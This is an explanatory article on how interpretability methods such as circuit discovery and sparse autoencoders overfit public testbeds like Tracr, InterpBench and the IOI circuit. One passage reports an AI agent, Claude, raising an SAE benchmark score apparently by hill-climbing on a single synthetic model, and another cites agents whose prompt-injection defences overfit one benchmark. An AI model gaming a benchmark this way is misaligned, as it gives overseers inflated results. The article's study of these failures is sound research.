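# Overfitting interpretability methods to public benchmarks and testbeds

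## Interpretability methods, public testbeds and the two ways of overfitting

An interpretability method is a procedure for producing claims about what happens inside a trained neural network, such as which parts carry out a task or which concepts its internal numbers represent. Researchers develop and compare these methods on a small number of public testbeds. A testbed is a model with a task, or a set of synthetic data, on which anyone can try out a method. A benchmark is one or more testbeds with fixed data and a fixed metric. In machine learning, overfitting means matching the available examples so closely that performance falls on new ones. Interpretability methods can overfit too, when developers adjust a method until it does well on the familiar testbeds but the improvement doesn't carry over to models it wasn't tuned on.

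People want to use interpretability methods to evaluate, predict and control what AI systems do, so they need to know which ones work. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find existing comparisons hard to trust because papers use incompatible metrics, often report hand-picked examples or tasks on which the method does well, and leave out simple baselines.

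### Inside a transformer

Most of the testbeds involve transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this list and adds something to it. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. Because these components only add to the stream, its value at any layer is the token's starting representation plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) likens the stream to a memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones. At the end, the model turns the stream into a logit, or raw score, for each possible next token. A component's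 activations are the numbers it produces on a given input.

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher or algorithm has picked out as carrying out a task. The best-known one is for indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, to 26 heads in seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

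### Finding a circuit and scoring it

Researchers study what a component does by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with another value and observing the output. The choice of value matters. Later components may rely on the average activation as a kind of constant, which setting the activation to zero would remove, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they used zero. They instead used the average activation over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the sentence structure.

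Activation patching takes the replacement activation from one specific other input. A researcher runs the model on the Mary-and-John sentence, then on a counterfactual version in which Mary does the giving and the right answer is "John". They then copy one head's activation from the second run into the first, let the rest of the network recompute, and measure how far the logits move from "Mary" towards "John". A large shift means the head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences.

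Doing this by hand for every connection would take forever. Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection at a time; if the task score changes by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm deletes the connection, and whatever survives is the circuit. That still costs one run of the model per connection. Attribution patching replaces the experiment with a linear estimate:

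s ≈ (∂m/∂h) · (h_original − h_counterfactual)

Here h is the activation that travels along a connection, m is the task score, and the derivative ∂m/∂h measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in h. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield estimates for all connections. The estimate is inaccurate where the network responds to a change in a strongly non-linear way, so refined versions average the derivative over several intermediate points. All these procedures have settings that somebody has to choose, such as the threshold, the replacement value, the counterfactual sentences and the number of intermediate points.

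The usual score for the result is faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. For m they use the logit difference between the right answer and the answer that fits the counterfactual input. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

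For example, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names, and that their circuit's is 0.46 lower, at 3.10. They describe this as 87% of the full performance, which amounts to setting m(∅) to zero. If the fully ablated model still scored 1.00 (an invented number), the same circuit in the same model would have f = (3.10 − 1.00) / (3.56 − 1.00) = 0.82. Faithfulness can also rise above 1, since some heads in GPT-2 small lower the right answer's score, and a circuit without them may outperform the whole network. A faithfulness figure is therefore close to meaningless without the ablation and baseline used to compute it.

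A circuit made of attention heads does not show what the activations represent. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than its activations have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate these features. In the notation of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), it maps an activation vector x to a vector z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), which is usually much longer and mostly zeros, and then reconstructs x as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active entries in z. Researchers hope that each entry of z, called a latent, will represent one meaningful feature.

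### Why ground truth is scarce

Ground truth here means the correct answer about a model's internals, and nobody has it for an ordinary language model. Lindner and colleagues observe that it is unclear whether an interpretation has succeeded, because training sets the weights automatically and no one writes down the program they implement. The same problem applies to SAEs, since, as Chanin notes, a language model's "true features" are unknown and the field uses proxy scores instead.

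Faithfulness is also a proxy. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical parallel circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A method that finds only one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score but misses half of the mechanism.

Developers get around the problem either by building a known circuit into a model or by agreeing on a well-studied case. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues, takes the first approach. It turns a short human-written program, such as one that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", directly into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known from the start. A related approach trains a network to implement a chosen circuit, which makes the weights look more like those of an ordinary model.

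*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calls IOI the most-replicated task in circuit discovery and therefore checks its implementations of six algorithms against Wang and colleagues' list of heads in the IOI circuit. That list now serves as an answer key, although Wang and colleagues compiled it with the same kinds of tools that it helps to evaluate.

SAEs can be tested on toy superposition models, which are small networks that must represent a known set of features in fewer dimensions than there are features, and on larger synthetic datasets whose features are also known. SynthSAEBench, for example, builds artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions and scores how many of them an SAE recovers without being shown them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) instead uses real language models, where the true features are unknown, and evaluates SAEs on eight measures, such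 as whether a few latents are enough to tell which profession a text is about.

MIB spans four tasks and five models and covers both circuits and features. Model organisms are another kind of testbed. Researchers train these models to have a known behaviour so that others can test whether a method finds it.

### Overfitting the explanation, overfitting the method

Two things can overfit. The first is the fitted object, which is the circuit, SAE or simplified model that a method returns. It may describe the network well on the prompts used to find it but badly on others.

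Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) show this in a small setting in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, then simplified the second attention layer by keeping only the main directions of the vectors that determine where a head attends. They computed those directions from 1,000 training sequences. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original still predicted almost perfectly, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. The researchers used a standard simplification and were not trying to score well on a benchmark. Such gaps can also arise without a data sample. Another simplification, which used no data, made the model slightly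 better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, and so overstated how well the original generalizes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that explanations create an illusion of understanding when researchers validate them only on the distribution that produced them.

The method itself can also overfit. A developer tries a new threshold, a different ablation or another sparsity penalty, runs the benchmark, and keeps what scores best. The next team starts from that version. Chanin describes progress on SAEs this way, as a long run of small comparisons, each building on the last. Even if every circuit or SAE along the way passed a test on held-out prompts, the design still reflects information about the benchmark, because hundreds of choices were based on its scores. Mueller and colleagues warn of this in a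 footnote to their choice of tasks: "Studying the same tasks can lead to hill-climbing on narrow distributions." They add that new models and task settings could confirm that earlier advances are real.

Methods overfit through two mechanisms, which have different remedies. One is selection on noise, which means picking the variant that scored best partly by luck. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design that differed in a single setting, using three random seeds for each. On nine of the metric settings in the audit, a different variant scored best with each seed, so rerunning the comparison with a new seed would have changed the winner. Repeating the experiment on the same testbed reveals this kind of overfitting, because the winner's advantage shrinks.

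Fitting to testbed quirks means picking design choices that do help on one testbed, but only because of properties that other models lack. The advantage survives a repeat run on the same testbed but disappears on other material. A likely case comes from a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*. Its author, one of SynthSAEBench's developers, had Anthropic's AI model Claude work on improving SAEs on that benchmark's single synthetic model. The F1 score, which measures how well latents fire when the right feature is present by balancing misses against false alarms, rose from 0.88 to 0.97, as high as a classifier trained on the correct answers. The author suspects too much hill-climbing on that one model. Early trials on real language models were mixed. One of the main changes seemed to break at its tuned setting, and at gentler settings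 its effect was hard to tell from noise.

That evidence is at most suggestive, and its author grants in the comments that some of the gain is probably noise. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides a cleaner measurement from a neighbouring field. AI agents searched for ways to make a model resist prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the text it reads). When they optimised against only one benchmark, the winning recipe achieved 70.9% of the possible remaining improvement on it. On two prompt-injection benchmarks the agents had not seen, the figures were −11.9% and 2.0%.

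Using more seeds and more test examples reduces selection on noise but doesn't reduce overfitting to a testbed's quirks. It may even make the quirks easier to fit, since more precise scores make it clearer which quirks a method can exploit to score higher.

Picking the best of many runs can be reasonable. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained small classifiers on the activations of Google's Gemini model to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Results varied a lot between seeds, and by choosing among seeds they found classifiers that did better on both the validation data and separate test data. This is sensible if the aim is to deploy one good classifier. It would be evidence that one classifier design beats another only if the other design had as many attempts.

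### Four levels of newness

Whether a test can catch any of this depends on what is new in it. Evaluation material can be new at four levels.

Testing on new inputs takes the least work. The inputs can be fresh draws from the same source or prompts that differ in a planned way. *Beyond Patching* (2026) paraphrased the prompts in eleven circuit benchmarks, at least five times each, changing the wording but keeping the required next token. Only this level tests a fitted circuit directly, because researchers can freeze the circuit and run it on the new prompts. From the second level on, they have to run the method again to get a new circuit, since an IOI circuit, for example, does not apply to arithmetic. Those levels therefore test the method.

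Testing a method on new tasks reveals design choices that suit one kind of problem, such as telling two names apart. Mueller and colleagues chose two of their four tasks because hardly anyone in the field had studied them. Testing on new models reveals choices that suit one network. Biderman and colleagues point out that most circuit work examines a single model, often a single snapshot of it, and that we typically do not know whether a circuit in GPT-2 small also exists in GPT-2 medium or in a copy trained from another seed. In MIB, patching every connection exactly gave the best IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, but on the same task in Qwen-2.5 it did much worse than estimates that need less compute.

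The last level is a new kind of testbed, such as naturally trained weights instead of compiled ones, or a language model's own features instead of synthetic ones. Ten compiled programs may count as ten tasks and still share the oddities of compiled weights. Model organisms can also differ in kind from one another. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that their interpretability depends strongly on how they were trained.

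| What is new | Overfitted circuit or SAE | Selection on noise | Testbed quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes, with the object frozen | Luck with the prompts; luck with seeds needs fresh runs | Only quirks of wording or vocabulary |
| Tasks | No, the method must refit | Yes, mixed with quirks | Quirks of the old task |
| Models | No, the method must refit | Yes, mixed with quirks | Quirks of the old model |
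| Kinds of testbed | No, the method must refit | Yes, mixed with quirks | Quirks that a whole family of testbeds shares |

The "mixed" entries are hard to interpret in practice. When a method's advantage vanishes on a new model, the original advantage could have come from luck or from quirks of the old testbed. Repeating the original comparison with new seeds and inputs before testing the new model separates the two. Any advantage that disappears in the repeat was noise, and a further loss on the new model suggests quirks. Both tests should measure the method's lead over a rival that nobody tuned on the old testbed, since raw scores can fall because the new task is harder for every method.

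## What compiled and purpose-trained circuits reward

Tracr's compiled models have a known circuit, but their weights look unlike those of any trained model, and a method can score well by relying on features that trained models lack.

### From a program to weights

Tracr takes programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. A RASP variable holds one value per token position. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, which an MLP can do. To move information between positions, a program uses "select" to mark which positions each position should read from, then "aggregate" to average a variable over the marked positions. A single attention head can perform both "select" and "aggregate".

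The running example of Lindner and colleagues computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiler turns this into a transformer in six steps.

1. It traces the program into a graph that runs from the tokens and positions through is_x to frac_prevs.
2. It works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed. For inputs of up to three tokens, frac_prevs can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
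3. It translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-built parts. The first line becomes an MLP, and the other two together become an attention head.
4. It assigns the parts to layers. The head needs is_x, so it has to come after the MLP. Since every transformer layer has attention first and an MLP second, the model needs two layers, and the first attention slot and the last MLP slot stay empty.
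5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream and reserves them throughout the network.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The finished model has 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the token, its position and a constant 1, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. Take the input "x a c x" (after a start token). The first attention layer adds nothing. The first MLP writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into the is_x slot. In the second attention layer, the third position attends equally to itself and the two positions before it, averages 1, 0 and 0, and writes 1/3. The last MLP adds nothing, so the full output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

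### Four oddities and the choices they favour

Every variable has its own directions, which line up with single coordinates of the residual stream, so anyone can read the computation off the activations. Lindner and colleagues warn that interpretability tools might exploit this. This layout favours methods that treat one neuron or one coordinate as a unit, and it does not reward separating overlapping features, since there are none. Rotating the coordinates would hide the variables from simple inspection, but their directions would still be perpendicular to each other.

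Unused components in a compiled model output exactly zero, so setting them to zero does no damage. This favours zero ablation, which can do damage in a trained model, where later layers may rely on an idle component's average output. The deletion threshold also becomes irrelevant, so results on compiled models don't help a developer choose one for a real model.

Most of the weights are also zero, which suits methods that push hard towards small circuits or read connections directly from the weights. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) concludes that developers can't tune the built-in preferences of circuit-finding algorithms on networks this unrealistic.

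Finally, compiled circuits have no training noise. The compiler uses hand-coded matrices, so there is no random initialization or order of training examples to vary. Some MLPs only approximate their function, which introduces small errors, but the model has no leftovers from training and no backup components that learned the same job. A method is therefore not penalized if it can't tell a weak contribution from an accidental one. RASP also cannot express circuits whose components make some tokens more likely and others less likely, as the heads in the IOI circuit do.

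These properties also put some methods at a disadvantage. Lindner and colleagues note that a method might depend on features of real models that compiled ones lack. Such a method would do badly on Tracr even if it worked well on real models.

Adding more programs does not change this. Thurnherr and Scheurer's *TracrBench* (2024) is a set of 121 transformers compiled from RASP programs that language models helped to write. They intend it for testing methods and call it unsuitable for developing them, because it is small and its weights differ so much from trained ones in sparsity and matrix rank (roughly, how many independent directions a weight matrix uses).

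### Zero ablation: perfect on Tracr, poor on language models

The ACDC paper, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), provides the clearest measurement of a design choice that helps on compiled models and hurts elsewhere. It tested ACDC on two Tracr models, the "x"-fraction program and one that reverses a list, and on three circuits that researchers had worked out by hand in two trained models. It compared ACDC with subnetwork probing (SP), which learns a mask over components by gradient descent, and with an older method that ranks components by a gradient-based importance score.

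They ran everything with two replacement values, zero and the activation from a corrupted input. Their score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the known circuit above one outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. They interpolated pessimistically between the circuits a method returned, which can pull its score well below 0.5.

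| Task | ACDC, corrupted | ACDC, zero | SP, corrupted | SP, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: fraction of "x" | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.829 |
| Tracr: reverse a list | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 |

In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later year, and in the Docstring task, a four-layer model fills in a variable name in Python documentation. On both Tracr models, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly at every threshold above zero when it replaced activations with zeros. On all three tasks in trained models, using zeros made both methods worse. A team that tuned its replacement value on Tracr alone would have picked the setting that lowers ACDC's score on IOI by a third of a point.

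Conmy and colleagues did not make that mistake. They preferred corrupted activations in their main experiments, many of which used IOI and other language tasks. Zeros did work better in one trained model, a small two-layer transformer that continues repeated sequences. All three methods found circuits closer to that model's full behaviour when they used zeros, and the researchers could not explain why. The table's results for language models also depend on scoring circuits by how closely their output probabilities match the full model's. With the task's own score, ACDC on Greater-Than did slightly better with zeros, though it was below 0.5 either way.

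The answer key was a second cause of the Tracr results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined the direct connection from the input to the attention head in the "x"-fraction model. The model uses only the position information this connection carries, which is the same for every input. Replacing the activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so a method that does this is correct to delete the connection. Setting the activation to zero destroys the position information, so a method that uses zeros keeps the connection. Conmy and colleagues' key listed the connections that matter under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a key that matched ablation by replacement, all three algorithms recovered both circuits perfectly.

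They had also changed the two rival algorithms to score connections instead of whole components, so the key was not the only difference. Conmy and colleagues had themselves noticed the problem with positions. They report randomizing the position information in corrupted inputs so that ACDC would not miss the components that depend on it, but their scores with corrupted activations were still low.

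So even a compiled model has no single correct circuit until someone decides what counts as removing a component. The connection belongs in the circuit if working out the position is part of the task, but not if the position is given. A method whose ablation happens to match the one used for the answer key will look better than other methods, but this doesn't show how well it would do on a model without a key.

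### Training a known circuit into ordinary-looking weights

Training compiled models a little makes their weights more natural, but it can also make the original program a partly wrong description of how they work. Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x"-fraction model still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A sorting model also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The compiled program stored each token's target position as a choice among separate slots, while the compressed model seemed to have switched to a single number.

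Interchange intervention training (IIT) deals with this by making the circuit part of the training objective. It needs a high-level model H, such as a Tracr program, and a transformer L to train. The researcher assigns each variable V in H to a component Π(V) in L. Training then draws a base input b and a source input s, and performs the same swap in both models: run the model on b, but give the chosen variable the value it has on s. The loss penalizes any difference between the results:

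L_IIT = Σ Loss( H(b, with V from s), L(b, with Π(V) from s) )

For example, let b be "x a c x" and s be "a a x a". Swapping in is_x from s gives 0, 0, 1, 0, so the program outputs 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. The transformer must give the same output when the MLP assigned to is_x takes its activation from s. If it does for all pairs of inputs, that MLP carries is_x.

The weakness is that IIT never touches components without an assigned variable. They can quietly do part of the work. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second loss in strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). It picks an unassigned component U and demands that swapping its activation leaves the correct answer y_b unchanged:

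L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, L(b, with U from s) )

A third, ordinary loss trains the model to answer correctly without any swaps. Gupta and colleagues used the method to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. Eighty-five implement RASP programs, including 59 from *TracrBench*, and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The models have up to four heads per layer, while the Tracr versions usually have one or two, so that some heads can be outside the circuit.

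The strict loss works for the kind of swap it trains on, but less well when components are set to zero. In the 16 models of the main evaluation and the IOI model, no component outside the circuit changed more than 9% of outputs when its activation came from another input, whereas plain IIT left several outside components with large effects. But in a model that compares opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed 75% of outputs.

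The "x"-fraction program is in InterpBench too, so the two versions can be compared. Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside its circuit with average activations and counted an output as correct if it stayed within 0.05 of the original. Accuracy fell to about 0%. With a tolerance of 0.25, which is large for a fraction, it was 84%. Using zeros instead of averages (zero ablation) gave 13% at the 0.05 tolerance. Accuracy probably fell because the strict loss stops components outside the circuit from responding to the input but lets them contribute a constant amount, which the rest of the network can come to rely on. Removing many components at once may also produce activations the model doesn't normally encounter, as it does in ordinary models. Most of the classification models lost less accuracy. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely true, but add that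 many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

A developer testing the same program would therefore choose opposite settings depending on how the model was built. Zero ablation looks ideal on Tracr's version, while swaps between inputs look ideal on InterpBench's version because its training enforced clean behaviour under exactly those swaps. The developer can't infer from either result which replacement value to use on a language model.

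### How natural the weights are, and who wins

Gupta and colleagues measured realism in two ways. They compared each model's weight distribution with that of a transformer trained normally on the same task, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. On the "x"-fraction task, the divergence was 6.87 for Tracr and 0.16 for SIIT. They also ran ACDC on each kind of model at many thresholds, ablated whatever it rejected, and checked whether accuracy rose and fell in the same pattern as in the normally trained model. The correlation, averaged over five tasks, was 0.80 for SIIT and 0.57 for Tracr.

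Plain IIT did slightly better on both measures, at 0.12 and 0.86. The strict loss may therefore make models somewhat less realistic, although the researchers consider the differences too small to support a claim. The "natural" comparison models are also tiny transformers trained on one algorithmic task, so they are very different from language models. A histogram of weights also doesn't show how the weights work together.

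They then ranked five circuit-finding methods on the 16 main models, again by the area under the ROC curve for connections. The methods were ACDC, SP, a version of SP that masks connections instead of components, edge attribution patching (EAP, which applies the linear estimate to every connection), and EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG, which averages the derivative over several points). ACDC ranked first, but its margin over the other methods varied widely. The effect size below is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score of the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

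| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| SP on components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| SP on connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is substantially better than both versions of SP. But on their own scale, an effect counts as small only from 0.56 upwards, so ACDC's lead over the connection version is statistically detectable but negligible. Much of its advantage over the original SP probably comes from the scoring. A method that selects components has to include or exclude all the connections between two components together, which Miller and colleagues point out can make it impossible to rank the connections correctly.

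These results also probably reflect a quirk of the testbed. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the models, possibly because they had trained each one until it passed 100% of the swap tests. SP and EAP both depend on gradients, while ACDC removes connections and measures the effect. Regular EAP's poor results may therefore be due more to how InterpBench models finish training than to EAP itself. This explanation is incomplete, since EAP-IG also uses gradients and did well. But a developer who iterated on InterpBench would learn to distrust single-point gradients, and could not tell from either realism measure that this lesson came from the training procedure.

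Some researchers now train methods on these circuits directly. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a model that learns from solved examples to locate circuits. InterpBench has too few distinct combinations of model and task for this, so the project added more. It used 25 cases for cross-validation and held out 16, keeping related cases on the same side of the split. This is a fair test of whether the learned method works on new programs. But because the held-out circuits were built in the same way, the test can't show whether the method has learned patterns specific to strict training.

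Other extensions are meant to make the models messier. For the 69 models they added after their evaluation, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the unused components at once, to stop the network from learning backups that take over whenever one component is disturbed. The same training method can also route several known circuits through one shared MLP, in the hope of making its neurons polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Models of this kind were released before their neurons had been tested for polysemanticity. Without that test, they can't yet be used to evaluate SAEs, and the standard InterpBench models have too few features for this.

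### A testbed that reads stories

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats the worry that results on synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to naturally trained transformers. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) get a known answer in a different way. They train a five-layer language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active at each token, setting the rest to zero. No one writes the algorithm in advance, but the list of parts is known, because every MLP output is a sum of eight vectors, one per active neuron.

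The neurons are also fairly easy to understand. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and then used it to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 66.7% for those in one with equally wide MLPs. Small groups of neurons could reproduce individual predictions. For 14 of 15 extra prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough for a faithfulness of 0.95, and the median was 12. Faithfulness was computed by zeroing all other neurons, which changes little in a model where nearly all neurons are at zero anyway. This model therefore has the same bias towards zero ablation as Tracr's models, even though it was trained on natural text.

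Korznikov and colleagues used the model to compare SAEs with transcoders. An SAE reconstructs an MLP's output from that output, while a transcoder predicts it from the MLP's input. For each true neuron, they took the vector it adds to the stream and found the most similar vector that each method had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also scored higher at other sparsity levels and with two other training variants, using three seeds each.

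The transcoder's lead is robust on this model, but it could be much smaller on an ordinary language model. A transcoder is a wide layer that keeps only its few most active units, which is almost the same form as the MLP it imitates here. In the main experiment it even had the same width and number of active units, so it was capable of learning the MLP exactly. An ordinary language model's MLP does not have this form, and repeating the comparison with more SAE and transcoder seeds can't show whether the lead would hold there. All 35 Sparse Transformers that the team released, with different widths and sparsity levels, also share one training seed, so nobody knows how much the result depends on that seed.

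Another of the team's experiments suggests a better test. They trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate the sparse one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. The sparse neurons could serve as a reference for methods that have to undo this mixing, without the model's form favouring the transcoder.

### What a rising score means

All these testbeds face the same dilemma. Researchers don't know which algorithm an ordinarily trained model has learned, but if they force a known algorithm into a model, the training method and the algorithm may be unrealistic. This makes a rising score on InterpBench harder to interpret than one on an ordinary capability benchmark. When a language model answers more exam questions, it has improved at something people can check directly. A method that recovers more InterpBench circuits may have improved at finding circuits in general,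 or only at finding the kind that strict training produces.

The case for building such benchmarks anyway is that when the circuit is known, an explanation can be checked against it. The main remaining question is then whether the model is realistic enough, which researchers can measure and improve. Gupta and colleagues also describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that can't find accurate circuits in such small models won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art ones. Lindner and colleagues likewise call tests on compiled models a minimum bar.

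The first part of this answer is sound, but the minimum bar is less reliable than it seems because it assumes that the artificial models are easier in every respect that matters. ACDC with corrupted activations scored 0.200 on the list-reversing program and 0.869 on IOI. Applying the bar strictly would have meant discarding the better setting for language models, because the answer key assumed a different ablation. Regular EAP's failure on InterpBench could be a similar case if the tiny gradients caused it. A failure on these testbeds isn't enough to reject a method, but it is a good reason to find out what went wrong, which is feasible in a network small enough to inspect by hand.

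Small gains deserve more suspicion than outright failures. Developers can check them easily, since InterpBench's programs also exist as Tracr models and anyone can train a normal transformer on the same tasks. If one method beats another on the strictly trained version of a program but loses on the compiled version, the task can't explain the reversal. Gupta and colleagues reported results on both versions only for ACDC, which found the right components at least as well in the Tracr version for almost every program. So we don't know whether the five methods would rank the same on the Tracr models.

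## What the indirect-object-identification circuit rewards

GPT-2 small learned indirect object identification from ordinary text, so the task avoids the problem of artificial weights. But nobody built the circuit in, so developers check their methods against the one that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand on a narrow set of sentences. A method can therefore score well either by finding what the model computes or by reproducing that team's choices.

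### Twenty-six heads and fifteen templates

A simple way to solve IOI is to list the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that directly affect the output, then for heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input. The table describes what they found, using the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

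| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
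| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when an experimenter ablates the name movers |

The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass on which name occurred twice and where it first appeared. The position has more than twice the effect of the name. Adding words before the sentence made no difference, so the position signal probably encodes the distance between the two mentions.

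The indirect-object-identification prompts come from 15 sentence templates, each in two versions that differ in which name comes first. In 13 of the templates, one person gives another an object, and in the other two, one person speaks to another after an argument. Every prompt stops after "to". A program fills the gaps from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects, all of them single tokens. It can produce as many prompts as a developer wants, but only from these 30 sentence frames.

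### One team's conclusion as the answer key

IOI was a sensible choice of target. GPT-2 small is public and small enough for exhaustive experiments, and it gives the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues published their code and a named list of heads, and their analysis was, to their knowledge, the largest attempt at the time to trace a natural behaviour through a language model from end to end. Anyone with a new method can run it on the same model and count how many of the 26 heads it finds. A random pick of 26 of the model's 144 heads would include between four and five of them on average.

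Such a count treats the list as ground truth, which Wang and colleagues did not claim it was. They were surprised that ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and from these they kept as backup heads the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a choice they call arbitrary. Nearly a third of the list depends on that cut-off. The backup heads also contribute little while the name movers are working, so it is reasonable for a method that measures effects in the intact model to leave them out. A method that finds only the other 18 heads recovers 69% of the list.

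The published circuit contains no MLPs either, because Wang and colleagues kept them all intact when they tested it. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them together destroyed the model's ability to do the task. A method that includes some of these MLPs may well be right, but comparing its results with the published circuit can't confirm that.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then comparing their performance. The two performed alike when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But the full model was evidently using something the circuit lacked, because a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two 3.09 apart in logit difference, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

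A smaller circuit can be more faithful than the published one. Wang and colleagues also built a 13-head circuit by leaving out the backup heads, the negative name movers and some weaker heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the published 26-head circuit's was 0.46 lower than the model's. They preferred the larger circuit because it held up better when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. A method that returned exactly the 13 heads in the smaller circuit would have found a more faithful circuit, but it would recover only half of the published list used as the answer key.

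*Beyond Patching* shows the two kinds of score diverging for a new method, spectral circuit analysis, which ranks heads by the patterns their gradients share across paraphrases. On IOI, corrupting the method's top-ranked heads damages performance about as quickly as corrupting those chosen by EAP and its variants. But its average precision against the 26 heads is 0.69, while the EAP variants reach 0.86 to 0.89. Much of the gap comes from induction and duplicate-token heads that the new method ranks lower. Whether the lower precision makes the method worse depends on how much one trusts the list of 26 heads.

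### Settings that a developer can tune

Even with the key fixed, a developer can raise a score on IOI in many ways. The most obvious is to adjust the threshold for including a connection in the circuit, and the best threshold depends on other settings. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on the Docstring task at two thresholds, which produced circuits of 129 and 52 connections. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the smaller circuit had a faithfulness of 0.990 and the larger one 0.729. When they used activations from another prompt instead, the smaller circuit fell to 0.866 and the larger one rose to 0.918.

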